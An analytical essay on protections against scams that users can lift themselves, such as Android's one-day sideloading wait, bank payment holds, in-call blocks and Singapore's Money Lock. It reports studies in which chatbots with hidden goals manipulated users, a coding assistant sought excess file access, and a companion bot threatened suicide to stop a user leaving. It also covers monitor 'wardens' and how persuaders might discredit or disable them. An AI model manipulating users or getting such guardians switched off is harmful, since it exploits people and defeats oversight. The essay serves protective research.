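- A woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but her companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should keep it.
- A man who wanted to leave the app Kindroid went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so alive.
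- A woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but it scared her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship.

Three accounts can't show how common this is, especially as some of the people the researchers recruited had written about their relationships online. But they suggest that short experiments may miss the effect of guilt in longer relationships. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept people talking to Jessie, whom they had known for 15 minutes. Guilt might matter more with a companion of several months, or with a fraudster who has been ringing Joan since spring.

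### Advice that people can ignore

The weakest protection is a warning that the user is free to ignore. The user has nothing to unlock, so u is already 1, and the warning can help only by lowering h. If protections that leave the decision to the user added nothing, such a warning should be the most clearly useless of them. Three experiments have tested this kind of warning.

*LLM Wardens* had 120 people each make four decisions while talking to an AI: whom to hire, which files a coding assistant could access, which plan to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund that paid the broker a high fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker model that read the conversation and sent them private notes about possible manipulation.

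The manipulative AI got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The warden reduced the AI's success rate by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task and 38 in the board task. The reduction in the hiring task was 19 points, which could be due to chance. No group made the decisions without an AI, so some of the 65.4% may be mistakes that people would have made anyway.

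The researchers also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which language models played the users. Without a warden, the manipulative AI succeeded in 34.7% of them. This fell to 13.5% with a weak warden, which was no more capable than the simulated user, and to 10.8% with a warden as capable as the manipulator, so even the weak warden provided most of the benefit. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so these numbers are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect Joan.

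*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of warnings. In the study, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with GPT-4o. At five fixed points in each task, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattering the user or warmly recommending a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative. The user then had to accept or reject what it was pushing.

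The guardian was a cartoon dog next to the chat. The researchers divided people into five groups:

- One group had no dog.
- Two groups had a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example.
- Two groups saw the dog bark when it detected manipulation. One could dismiss the warning, and the other had to write a response before continuing.

People with no dog to warn them went along with the manipulation 71.7% of the time. The rate was 53.7% among those who could dismiss the warning, which was the only significant improvement. The researchers had predicted that requiring a written response would work best, but the rate in that group was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. With only about 30 people per group, the experiment can't rule out that writing a response helps a little or gets in the way. But it doesn't support the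 idea that a warning protects people better if it takes more effort to get past.

The third experiment used a much more detailed warning. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, tags marked its manipulative replies, and these participants could click to see which phrase was manipulative, how it might affect them and what aim it served. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants who saw no warnings.

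This result shows what a warning can do if the guardian knows exactly which tactics the persuader is using. The chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the tags came from that plan. Smith and colleagues also had a language model try to identify the tactics from the text alone, as a real guardian would have to, but its labels agreed with those of two human readers at a rate close to chance. The human readers agreed only moderately with each other. People in the warned group could probably also guess what the researchers hoped to find, which may have influenced how they rated their beliefs afterwards.

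The wardens and the cartoon dog helped even though they had no access to the persuader's plans. This suggests that a guardian can help without correctly identifying each tactic. It may be enough to tell someone, at the right moment, that the advice looks one-sided and what they could do about it.

A protection can therefore help against these persuaders even if the user can overrule it. Participants could freely ignore every warning, yet many changed their decisions. The warnings probably helped by giving people a consideration that the persuader had left out, at a point when they might not have thought of it themselves. They did not always work, and the manipulative AI in *LLM Wardens* still got its way three times in ten with the warden watching.

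### False alarms and false security

A guardian that warns too often can talk people out of good decisions. *LLM Wardens* measured this by including honest AIs among the advisers. People advised by an honest AI made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often when the warden was present.

Some of these mistakes were worse than others. In the hiring task, the warden mistook ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it sometimes treated honest advice about expected returns as manipulation. It also objected when an honest coding assistant asked to read the folder for the website it was building, but this did little harm because people usually offered to upload the particular files instead.

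Even a small rate of false alarms can spoil many good decisions if most conversations are honest. Suppose that 1 in 100 conversations in which Joan takes advice is manipulative, and that the average rates from the experiment apply to her. In 1,000 conversations, 10 would be manipulative and 990 honest. The warden would prevent 3.5 bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. It would be worth having only if a bad decision harmed her, on average, more than 24 times as much as a spoiled good one.

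Losing her savings is far more than 24 times as bad as paying the roofer a day late, so warnings about large transfers easily pass this test, though warnings about hotel bookings probably don't. A guardian that warns only when a lot is at stake would avoid most of the harm that warnings do and keep most of their benefit.

We can't learn much about false alarms from the other two experiments, because every conversation in them contained manipulation. A sign telling people to distrust everything might have worked just as well. In the simulations for *LLM Wardens*, a standing instruction to be sceptical was competitive with the wardens, although several wardens did better.

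Warnings could also make people feel safer than they are. If Joan thinks the guardian will catch any trick, she may stay on a call that she would otherwise have ended. If the guardian halves the risk of each suspicious call but she takes twice as many of them, she is about as likely to lose her money as before. The experiment by Smith and colleagues couldn't detect this, because everyone had to send at least seven messages regardless of the warnings. A guardian that tells Joan to hang up and ring the number on her bank card would have less of this problem than one that comments during the call.

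### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

It seems natural that a warning works by making people notice the manipulation, after which they resist it. The evidence for this is mixed.

In *AI Watchdog*, people could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but four in five never flagged any of the manipulative messages. The warnings that reduced compliance by 18 points didn't lead to significantly more flagging, or to more awareness of manipulation when the researchers asked about it afterwards, so people can resist manipulation without being able to identify it. People who were better at telling real news from fake flagged slightly more messages, but they were no less likely to do what the chatbot wanted.

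Users can also notice manipulation and go along with it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which shoppers who correctly recognized that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it was promoting. A woman interviewed by Chen and Hiniker suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she thought the companion might be the one who needed company. People who read Jessie's "one more thing" rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more eager to leave the app.

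The people who got Smith and colleagues' detailed warnings thought worse of the chatbot's ethics and intentions, and their beliefs also moved less.

So knowing that the caller is manipulative may not be enough to protect Joan. She might find him pushy and some of what he says odd, but still send the money in case thieves really are in her account. A warning that tells her how to check her account without his help may protect her better than one that only describes his tactics. *LLM Wardens* found a similar pattern in simulations that used language models as the users. The manipulative AI succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concerns and recommend what to do than when it could only report a risk.

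It also means that asking people whether they can spot a scam is a poor way to evaluate a guardian, and that checking whether the money leaves the account is a better one.

### Persuaders that did not know about the guardian

In all three experiments with warnings, the persuader had no instructions to deal with the guardian and apparently didn't know it was there. This weakness matters a great deal for the reduction argument.

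In *LLM Wardens*, the warden's notes were private, the manipulative AI's general instructions didn't mention a warden, and the simulated users were told never to mention it. In *AI Watchdog*, the chatbot manipulated people only when its script told it to and was helpful the rest of the time, so it could not adapt its tactics to the watchdog's warnings. Smith and colleagues used the same chatbot with and without the warnings. They also told it to give up any tactic after three uses and to back off when the person resisted, which is the opposite of what a determined fraudster would do.

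The results therefore apply to persuaders who don't yet expect a guardian. That may describe many callers while guardians are rare. If guardians become common, callers will learn to expect them, just as fraudsters have already learned to talk people into disabling Play Protect.

A caller who expects a guardian can prepare Joan for it. He might tell her that the thieves have taken over her phone and will send her fake warnings about him. When the real warning appears, it will seem to confirm his story. He may also learn about the guardian from Joan, who could easily read the warning aloud and ask him what it means. An AI caller could then give her a dozen reasons to ignore it, and the work of Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that AI persuaders are best at making large numbers of claims.

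It is hard to say how much of the benefit would survive this. The 30.4% might rise most of the way back to 65.4%, or it might rise only a little, since the guardian hears the caller's attempt to discredit it and can respond. The warden already had instructions to speak up about false urgency and attempts to get around established procedures, and a story about fake warnings would probably count as one or the other.

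None of the six studies measured how often people turn off a guardian because a persuader asks them to. The closest test is the file task in *LLM Wardens*, where a manipulative coding assistant used a series of yes-or-no questions to seek access to all of the user's personal files, though it needed only a folder for the website. Like an unlock, granting this access changes permissions at the persuader's request, and the warden made people much less likely to agree. But nobody asked them to remove the warden, which advised them throughout.

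The simulations also included a small version of the AI-box game, in which an AI confined to a secure system asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. The operator was another language model, so we can't infer from this how a person would respond.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give people a guardian with a working off-switch, then tell some of the persuaders about the guardian and instruct them to try to get it turned off. Recording who turns it off and who then makes the harmful choice would give estimates of u and h. Comparison with a group that has no guardian would show how many losses the guardian prevents. Until someone runs this experiment, the value of u for a persuader who goes after the off-switch is a guess.

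## Waiting periods and extra steps

Most of the experiments above gave the persuader a single conversation. Joan's caller also wants to finish in one conversation, with both the unlock and the transfer done before she hangs up. A waiting period prevents this. He can still get her to request the unlock during the call, but the guardian stays on until the next day, and she must still want it off then.

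### What can happen during a wait

Joan may calm down. The caller frightened her about her savings, and that was partly why she didn't check his story.

Joan may also use the wait to check what she was told. Sameer Samat, who runs the Android ecosystem at Google, gave this as a reason for Android's one-day wait, according to The Hacker News' *Google Adds 24-Hour Wait for Unverified App Sideloading* (2026). He argued that people can probably find out within a day that their relative isn't in jail or that nobody is attacking their bank account. Checking works best against lies about facts that Joan can look up or ask about.

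Somebody else may notice, too. Joan's daughter might ring that evening and hear about the thieves. The caller can prevent that for an hour by keeping Joan on the phone, but preventing it for a day is much harder.

Finally, a wait breaks up a guided session. A caller who talks Joan through each step can correct her mistakes and answer her doubts as they come up. The next day, she has to find the setting on her own, or the caller has to reach her again.

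The passing of time alone probably does less. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on opinions faded by only about 1% a day, if it faded at a steady rate. It may well have faded faster at first, and panic surely passes more quickly than an opinion about a policy. Still, Joan may be as convinced the next morning as she was the night before. The wait helps her most if she learns something in the meantime that the caller didn't tell her.

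A caller who stays in touch can prevent much of this. He can ring at breakfast to keep her worried, and tell her not to speak to anyone at her branch because the thieves have a partner there. The wait also gives him a day to work out better answers to her doubts.

### How long a request survives

A simple model shows how much depends on this contact. Suppose that the user drops the request at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that the request survives a wait of T hours is then

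e^(−λT).

If λ is 0.05, about 95% of the remaining requests survive each hour, and about 30% of the original requests survive a full day. If the persuader's continued contact cuts λ to 0.005, about 89% survive the day. The table adds a third rate, for a persuader whom the user has trusted for months. All three rates are illustrative, not measured.

| Length of wait | No further contact (λ = 0.05) | Continued contact (λ = 0.005) | Long-trusted persuader (λ = 0.0005) |
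|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 day | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 4 days | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 10 days | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 30 days | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

A wait multiplies u, the chance of the unlock, by the surviving share. Suppose the caller can get 60% of people to ask for the unlock, and everyone who unlocks sends the money. A switch that works at once then prevents nothing. With a one-day wait, the chance of harm falls from 0.6 to 0.18 if the caller loses contact, and to 0.53 if he keeps it. So a wait can protect people even in the case that best suits the reduction argument, but most of the protection disappears if the caller can ring back.

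A longer wait would help against a caller who rings back, but it would have to be about ten times as long to have the same effect. Each extra day would also remove a smaller share of the remaining requests, because the caller keeps in touch with some targets and loses others. Suppose he keeps in touch with half and loses the other half. The first day then removes 41% of the requests, the second day 26% of those that are left, and the third day only 17%. After that, most of the people still waiting are the ones he is still talking to.

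The model applies to honest users as well. A hobbyist who has wanted a particular app for weeks will probably still want it tomorrow, so his λ may be as low as that of a victim whose caller rings every few hours. Because a wait tests persistence, it doesn't distinguish a determined user from a victim who gets regular encouragement.

What happens if the user does nothing when the waiting period ends also matters. If the guardian stays on until Joan confirms that she wants it off, she stays protected if she forgets, but if it switches off by itself, she has to remember to cancel her request.

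### Android's one-day wait, step by step

Android's new procedure combines a wait with several extra steps. Google now wants developers to register their apps and, in most cases, prove who they are. To install an app from a developer who has not done so, users must go through what Google calls the "advanced flow". Google designed it to protect people on coached calls like Joan's. In its March 2026 announcement, Google described scammers who threaten victims with financial ruin, legal trouble or harm to a loved one.

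The procedure starts with developer mode, a set of menus that most people never open. As TechRepublic explains, users reach it by tapping the phone's build number seven times. They then turn on a setting for apps from unverified developers and enter their screen lock. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, this step is meant to prevent accidents and "one-tap" bypasses. It probably does little to stop a coached victim, because the caller can tell her where to tap. It may trouble honest users more than victims, because people who act alone have to work out what to do.

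Next, the phone asks whether somebody is behind the request. *Take a look* (Simons, 2026) reported on screenshots that show this question, from one of the first users to get the new procedure. The question may make Joan think of something the caller left out. But he can tell her beforehand that the phone will ask whether anyone is helping her, and that she should say no because the thieves are watching her answers. Some people would find that instruction suspicious. Making Joan type an answer might not help much more, since in *AI Watchdog* a required response did no better than a warning people could dismiss.

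The phone then has to restart, which ends any call and any remote session that a scammer is using to watch the screen. A scammer who was controlling the phone remotely needs Joan's help to get back in. The restart is a smaller obstacle for one who only talks to her, because he can call again two minutes later or use her landline from the start.

The one-day wait follows the restart and is the only step that a caller cannot speed up by coaching the user well. Google does not offer a command that skips the wait, though it is open to considering one for future versions. If Google added one, callers could include it in their scripts.

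When the day is over, the user returns to the setting and confirms the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. This stops someone else from completing the change on the user's phone. It doesn't protect Joan if the caller has convinced her, because she can confirm the change herself.

Finally, she chooses between the seven-day permission and the indefinite one. Even the seven-day permission lets users install any number of apps from any number of unverified developers, according to Android Authority's *Android's new sideloading rules are here* (2026). Honest users have a reason to choose the indefinite one, because unregistered apps stop receiving updates when the setting is off.

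Google also lets people avoid repeating the wait. Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android's controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) describes a ten-minute grace period in which users who turn the setting off can turn it back on immediately. Forsythe confirmed in a video covered by Android Authority (2026) that users can also transfer the permission to a new phone. These are sensible concessions to hobbyists, but they mean that a persuader who gets Joan through the procedure once may never have to do it again.

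### What a patient persuader can still do

The wait is a defence against urgency, so a persuader can get past it by asking before anything is urgent. Suppose he writes to Joan on Monday about a free app for crossword fans, and mentions that her phone will make her wait a day. She has no reason to panic or to change her mind. On Tuesday, she allows such apps indefinitely. On Friday, he rings about thieves in her account and tells her to install a "security" app. The wait no longer applies, so she sees only the ordinary warning, which she can tap past.

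He could also avoid the procedure by using Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool that lets developers install apps on a phone from a computer. ADB is exempt from both the identity check and the wait. Most scammers would probably find it awkward to talk a retired bookkeeper through this, but an AI caller that could stay on the line as long as needed might succeed more often.

Or he could register as a developer, so that his app does not count as unverified. Google argues that registration would make it harder for him to come back with another app after the company removes the first. But Google offers students and hobbyists free accounts that let them share apps with a limited number of devices without showing a government ID. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google raised the limit from 20 devices to 50. That may be enough for a scammer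 who picks his victims by their savings, though of little use to one who sends malware to thousands of strangers.

The caller also may not need an app at all. He can ask Joan to transfer money through her own bank, which doesn't require changing this setting.

### The rollout so far

Google launched the procedure in August 2026 and began enforcing the registration rule in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September. The rule initially covers seven app stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*).

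It does not yet cover apps that people download directly from a website, according to Google's guidance for developers who distribute apps this way. This leaves out the fake store pages that BCA warned its Indonesian customers about. Indonesia is one of the first four countries, but for now a victim there can install an unregistered app from such a page without waiting a day.

The gap should close in 2027. According to Pogorelec, Google will extend the rule to all countries from January, starting with the same seven distributors and adding all other sources over several months. Until then, scam figures from the first four countries will be of little use for judging how well the wait works against fake store pages.

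According to Google, developers had registered millions of apps by November, and these made up more than 99% of installs worldwide. Few people will therefore ever need the procedure for an honest purpose, which should make a request to go through it more suspicious. But more than three billion people use Android, so even less than 1% of installs is a large number.

To find out how well the wait works, Google would have to ask people who start the procedure and don't come back why they stopped, or compare later fraud reports from people who faced the wait with reports from similar people who didn't. Counting the people who don't come back wouldn't be enough, because they could be victims who saw through the scam or hobbyists who gave up.

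### Whose phone it is

Many people who install such apps dislike the new procedure. Android Authority polled its readers after the March announcement, and 79% of more than 7,300 respondents thought it harmed Android's openness or was overkill. These readers chose to respond and are mostly enthusiasts, so the poll shows the views of the group that bears most of the burden, not those of Android users in general.

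More than 50 app developers and organisations, including the app store F-Droid and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, have objected to the registration rule behind the procedure. Biometric Update's *Fight over developer ID verification reshapes Android debate* describes an open letter to Google from civil rights and open-source groups. The groups fear that a central register of developers would invite surveillance, and that Google could use its new position to disable any app on every Android phone.

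The campaign Keep Android Open calls Google's procedure a "trap door" and counts nine steps, including the wait, to install software on a device that the user owns. It believes Google designed the procedure so that almost nobody would complete it. It also objects that the procedure runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without a new version of Android, so Google could make the steps harder or remove the option without asking anyone. The campaign considers the security argument a pretext, because Play Protect already scans for malware and criminals can register too.

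Google replies that users can still choose to sideload, or install apps from outside the official store. "Sideloading is not going anywhere", Samat said in *Google's Sameer Samat on Android Sideloading*, an interview with the podcast Android Faithful. He argues that many people's only computer is an Android phone, so a compromised phone can do them serious harm. He presents the procedure as something Google added after listening to critics of the registration rule. Google also told Android Authority that it had worked with power users to find a delay that was annoying but not a deal-breaker.

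The campaign's slogan that there is "no opt-out" is wrong, since its own page lists the steps for opting out. Criminals can register, but that doesn't show that the wait is useless, because registering burdens them and links their apps to one another. Still, Samat's assurance is only a promise. Google decides how long the wait is and whether the option exists, and the user can't change either. This helps protect Joan, because her caller can't talk her into shortening the wait, but it also leaves everyone who wants an unregistered app dependent on Google's goodwill.

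Google chose the one-day delay based on what power users would put up with, and that may not be long enough to defeat a scammer. To be sure, Google would need to know how quickly victims drop their requests.

### Holds on bank payments

A bank can delay the payment itself, which Joan may be unable to undo. British banks have had more freedom to do this since 2024. Before that, a bank could warn a customer that someone might be defrauding her, but she could ignore the warning, and the bank generally had to carry out her valid instruction (Evans and Patel, 2024, *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*).

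The new UK rule took effect on 30 October 2024, according to *FG24/6* (2024), guidance from the country's financial regulator, the FCA. It lets a bank hold a payment if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) adds that the bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, must need more time to make enquiries with the customer or a relevant third party, and may not hold the payment for longer than necessary. Lewis Silkin's *UK government makes regulations to give banks power to delay and investigate* (2024) says the rule gives banks up to 72 hours more than they had before, and the FCA puts the maximum at four business days.

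The rule also protects customers against needless holds. TLT's *Reforms to APP fraud regulation* explains that the bank needs more than speculation to justify a delay. It must normally tell the customer why it is delaying the payment and what it needs from her, and it must cover any charges and interest the delay causes. That would pay the late fee on the roofer's invoice, but it would do little to make up for Joan's loss if she missed out on a flat because her deposit arrived three days late.

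Every Android user who opts out has to wait, whereas a British bank holds only the payments it suspects. Honest customers therefore lose less time, but a hold can't stop a fraud the bank doesn't recognise. Suppose the bank suspects half of all fraudulent payments, and 30% of those it holds eventually go through. Then 65% of fraudulent payments still reach the fraudster. In this example, the bank would gain more by spotting more frauds than by holding suspicious payments for longer.

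Joan also can't end the hold herself, however well the caller coaches her. But if she does nothing and the bank finds nothing wrong, it sends the money, whereas on an Android phone the protection stays on until she comes back to turn it off.

A bank hold probably helps most because bank staff have a reason to use the time to investigate. They may know that the receiving account is three days old, or that other customers have reported it. Joan can't learn this by thinking it over, and the caller won't tell her.

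The caller will try to prepare Joan for the employee's questions. The coaching that gets victims past warnings on a phone can also work with a bank. He can tell her to say that the payment is for a new kitchen, that nobody asked her to make it, and that she has met the builder. A bank that relies on her answers will then mostly hear what he told her to say. If he has persuaded her that the bank's staff are involved in the theft, she will think that lying to them protects her savings.

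The bank can do better by asking for things that are harder to invent, such as the builder's written quote, or by contacting someone the caller hasn't prepared. The British rule lets the bank use the delay to make enquiries with a third party. The bank can also compare the payment with its own records. It can do all of this even if Joan still believes the caller.

### Frauds that can wait

Joan's caller depends on speed, but a fraudster who has spent four months befriending her, or who is selling her a fake investment, can wait. He can tell her the hold is ordinary bank bureaucracy and keep chatting with her until it ends.

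This limits how much money waits can save. Investment fraud made up nearly half of the losses that older Americans reported in the FBI's 2025 figures. Some of this fraud was quick, and some fake investments come with a deadline. But a victim who has believed in the investment for months will rarely change her mind during a one-day wait. In the table above, a four-day wait stops 99% of requests if the caller has lost contact, but only 5% if the persuader has long had the user's trust.

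A wait long enough to matter would be impractical. At the lowest rate in the table, the wait would have to be about 100 days to stop 70% of the requests, and few people would accept a bank that held their payments that long.

The victim of a slow fraud often pays more than once, so if the bank holds every payment, each hold gives her or her family another chance to notice. Suppose she makes ten payments and each is held for a day. At a λ of 0.005, the chance that at least one hold makes her stop is about 70%, compared with 11% for a single hold. At a λ of 0.0005, the chance is only 11% even after all ten holds. Unless she stops at the first hold, she will already have lost some of her money.

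A waiting period no longer protects users once they have a lasting permission. Someone who has allowed unverified apps indefinitely has already waited, perhaps months before a fraudster needed the permission. A wait before each large payment is more of a nuisance, but it forces the persuader to keep his story going every time he wants money.

When the persuader is a trusted friend, the pause is also more useful if it brings in new information. Joan has had four months to think about her friend, but all her information about him came from him. The bank might tell her that the account she is about to pay belongs to a company she has never heard of, or that the owner's name isn't the one her friend gave her. She might still excuse him, but he would now have to explain the discrepancy.

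## Limits on where, and with whose consent, a protection can be lifted

A persuader who can wait for months will outlast almost any delay. But he may still fail if Joan can't unlock her guardian while he is on the line, or if she first has to go to a bank or get her daughter's agreement. Designers can add any of these conditions to an unlock path.

### No unlocking during a call

Android users can normally turn off Play Protect in the settings, but not during a call. The restriction applies to ordinary phone calls and to voice and video calls in popular apps, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play Protect cannot be disabled during phone and video calls*.

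Kleidermacher (2025), Google's head of Android security engineering, announced two similar blocks in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025*. During a call, users can't install an app from a browser or messaging app for the first time, and they can't give an app accessibility permissions, which would let it read the screen and act on their behalf. These two blocks require Android 16, while the Play Protect one works on phones running Android 6 or later. Google applies them only if the other person on the call is not in the user's contacts, so Joan's daughter can still call to help her with her phone.

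Such a block depends only on whether Joan is on a call and whether she has saved the caller's number. It doesn't have to recognise manipulation, so the caller can't get past it by choosing better words. He also loses the chance to guide her live.

Even if a phone blocks a setting during calls, a scammer can tell the victim to hang up, change it and wait for him to call back. Android Authority's *Android 16 will fight scammers by blocking certain features during phone calls* (2025) raises this objection and gives two replies. The extra step interrupts the scammer and may make the victim suspicious. The phone also shows a message explaining that scammers often ask for this during calls, which may make the victim reconsider.

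Both replies seem right for some victims, but the caller is still on the line when the message appears, so he can explain it away before the victim hangs up. The block probably works best for people who need a lot of help changing the setting. If the change takes Joan six steps and she gets stuck on the third, the caller won't know until he calls back, and he can't help her then because the call turns the block back on.

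The block also leaves several gaps:

- It doesn't stop a persuader who coaches her by text message. An AI persuader might even prefer this, since it lost its lead over debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human message length and speed.
- A fraudster who has been Joan's friend for four months is probably in her contacts.
- Accessibility services that she turned on before the call keep working, according to Android Authority's *These new Android tools could stop scammers from robbing your loved ones* (2025).

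Google uses a milder measure for banking apps. If a user opens a participating app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller, the phone shows a warning, offers a button to end the call and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. Android Authority's *Android's in-call scam protection goes live in the US* (2025) reports Google's claim that this helped thousands of people in a British pilot end suspicious calls and avoid losses. The claim would be more useful if Google also said how many people waited the 30 seconds and kept sharing their screen.

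Google tested the Play Protect block in Singapore in 2024 before extending it worldwide. But the best-known figures from Singapore are for another pilot, in which Play Protect blocked risky apps from outside the official store whether or not the user was on a call. King (2024), in *How we're strengthening online safety in Singapore*, reported that this other pilot had stopped nearly 900,000 attempts to install such apps on over 200,000 devices in about six months. After Google extended the pilot to nine more markets, the total reached 36 million attempts on 10 million devices.

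These impressive numbers don't show how many frauds the pilot prevented. They work out to about four attempts per device, which could mean that scammers coached victims through several tries or that people kept trying to install a game they wanted. They also don't cover blocks during calls. Google could test those by counting how often people turn off Play Protect in the minutes after a call from a stranger.

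### Money that moves only in person

Singapore's banks restrict where customers can unlock their money. In November 2023, the three local banks introduced Money Lock, which lets customers set aside part of their savings so that nobody can transfer it online. MoneySense's *Money Lock feature*, a public guide to the scheme, describes it as a last line of defence against scammers who get into an account, for instance with malware.

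Customers can lock money in a few taps, but unlocking it usually takes a trip. The rules vary by bank:

- UOB unlocks money instantly at its own cash machines in Singapore, but not online or by phone, according to UOB's *Protect your money*. It also offers a separate LockAway account, from which customers can withdraw only at a branch.
- DBS has more than 1,200 machines that will do it. The customer needs a bank card and the account number, as DBS's *Lock your money like you lock your valuables* explains. Customers who keep their savings in a separate locked account can unlock it only between 8 am and 8 pm.
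- OCBC requires a card and PIN at a machine, or a visit to a branch, according to Retail Banker International's *OCBC extends Money Lock anti-scam security feature*.
- Citibank accepts requests at its cash machines and in person, but also through a telephone hotline once it has verified the customer, according to Citibank's *Money Lock*.
- Trust Bank lets customers unlock money with its app and a bank card, but makes them wait 12 hours, as Techgoondu's *As scams rise in Singapore, Trust Bank makes it harder to transfer* (2025) reports.

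These differences matter a lot if someone is coaching the customer. Joan would have to leave the house to unlock her savings at UOB, but she might be able to do so from home at Citibank. Trust Bank uses a waiting period instead of a location requirement, so its lock has the same strengths and weaknesses as other waiting periods.

Having to go to a machine to unlock money is a serious obstacle for a scammer who has taken over someone's phone, because he can't release the money from the phone. The Star's *Phish head curry* (2024) describes a retiree in her mid-60s who tried to order fish head curry from a Facebook advertisement. To order, she had to install an app, which was malware. Her phone blocked it at first, but the seller talked her through turning off the security settings. The scammers then took about S$33,000 from her accounts, but they could not take the S$110,000 or more that she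 had locked at OCBC. The bank called this the first reported case of the lock thwarting scammers.

So the scammers talked her into lifting one user-reversible protection and she lost some money, but another kept more than three-quarters of her savings safe. If the reduction argument is right, they could have talked her into lifting the second as well. They may have been about to try when a man pretending to be from the police rang her the next day, but her son was sitting beside her, and he took the phone and ended the call.

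Money Lock has become popular. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Oral reply to Parliamentary Question on Shared Responsibility Framework and Money Lock* (2024) reported that more than 78,000 accounts with over S$6.6 billion were locked in March 2024, and that 44% of the feature's users were 50 or older. By 30 June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked close to S$49 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). That averages about S$83,000 per customer, roughly twice the average loss among scam victims aged 65 or over in the first half of 2026.

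The amount of money the locks have saved is harder to estimate. In early 2024, Fintech News Singapore's *Over 61,000 Singaporeans utilise Money Lock, safeguarding over S$5.4 billion* reported no known fraud involving locked funds. But the feature was only a few months old, and people who lock their savings may be more careful than those who don't. Losses from phishing, in which scammers trick people into giving away their login or card details, fell from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026. Money Lock may have helped, but Singapore introduced many other measures around the same time.

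Victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026. A caller who can persuade a victim to transfer her savings may also be able to persuade her to go to a cash machine first and lift the protection while still on the phone.

Mothership's *Woman, 73, loses S$30,000 to MAS officer impersonation scam* (2025) reports that a man posing as an official of the Monetary Authority of Singapore told a 73-year-old woman she was suspected of money laundering and had to hand over cash for checks. She went to her bank and withdrew the daily limit of S$15,000 from a cash machine. Staff then authorised another S$15,000, which she withdrew six minutes after the first. The money was not in a Money Lock account, but the same trip would have been enough to unlock one.

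The caller rang again the next day to ask for another S$30,000. When she said she had trouble getting about, he apparently booked a car to take her to a different bank. He also told her to say she was buying gold for her grandchildren.

A victim may not have to go in person. Singapore's police report that scammers tell some people to hand their bank cards to a runner and reveal their PINs. If a machine requires only a card and numbers the victim knows, the bank can't be sure that its customer is the one using it. A branch that checks faces would not have this problem.

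Police also report that scammers are increasingly collecting cash, gold and luxury watches from victims in person. This may partly be displacement, in which a persuader switches to another target, route or time when one route becomes harder.

### When someone else has to agree

Suppose Joan can unlock her guardian only if her daughter agrees too. The caller now has to win over two people, or get Joan to win over the second one for him. If u₁ is the chance that Joan agrees, and a is the chance that her daughter agrees once Joan has, the chance of the unlock is

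u = u₁ × a.

The result depends heavily on a, as these made-up examples show:

| Persuader and second approver | Joan agrees | Daughter then agrees | Chance of unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persuader, daughter judges independently | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary persuader, daughter trusts Joan's word | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Very strong persuader, daughter judges independently | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

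If the daughter judges independently, requiring her approval halves the ordinary persuader's chances. But she may agree nine times in ten because Joan vouches for the request. Requiring her approval then prevents only a tenth of the unlocks, even though the persuader is no more skilled.

Adding independent approvers does little against the very strong persuader if he can persuade nearly anyone he can reach. Joan would need 14 independent approvers, including herself, to bring his chances below half. The reduction argument is right about this, but the daughter may be much harder to persuade than Joan if he can't reach her.

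It also matters whether everyone has to approve or just one person. Joan might name both her daughter and her nephew, in case one is on holiday. If either can approve, and each independently gives way half the time, the chance that at least one agrees is 0.75. The chance of the unlock then rises from 0.25 to about 0.38. If both have to agree, it falls to about 0.13, but Joan may have to wait a long time for the money to pay her roofer.

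DBS in Hong Kong has a strict version of this rule for some joint accounts. Its customers can lock savings in a "Money Safe". If an account normally needs every holder's signature, all the holders have to go to a branch together to lock or unlock the money, according to DBS's *Money Safe*. This combines second-party approval with a fixed place, so a caller can't collect the approvals separately by phone.

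Other schemes only notify the second person. In 2026, the board of the Central Provident Fund, Singapore's compulsory savings system, began letting members name up to two trusted contacts, who get copies of notifications about important transactions but don't have to approve the transactions. Without a waiting period, such a notice may come too late for the contact to step in.

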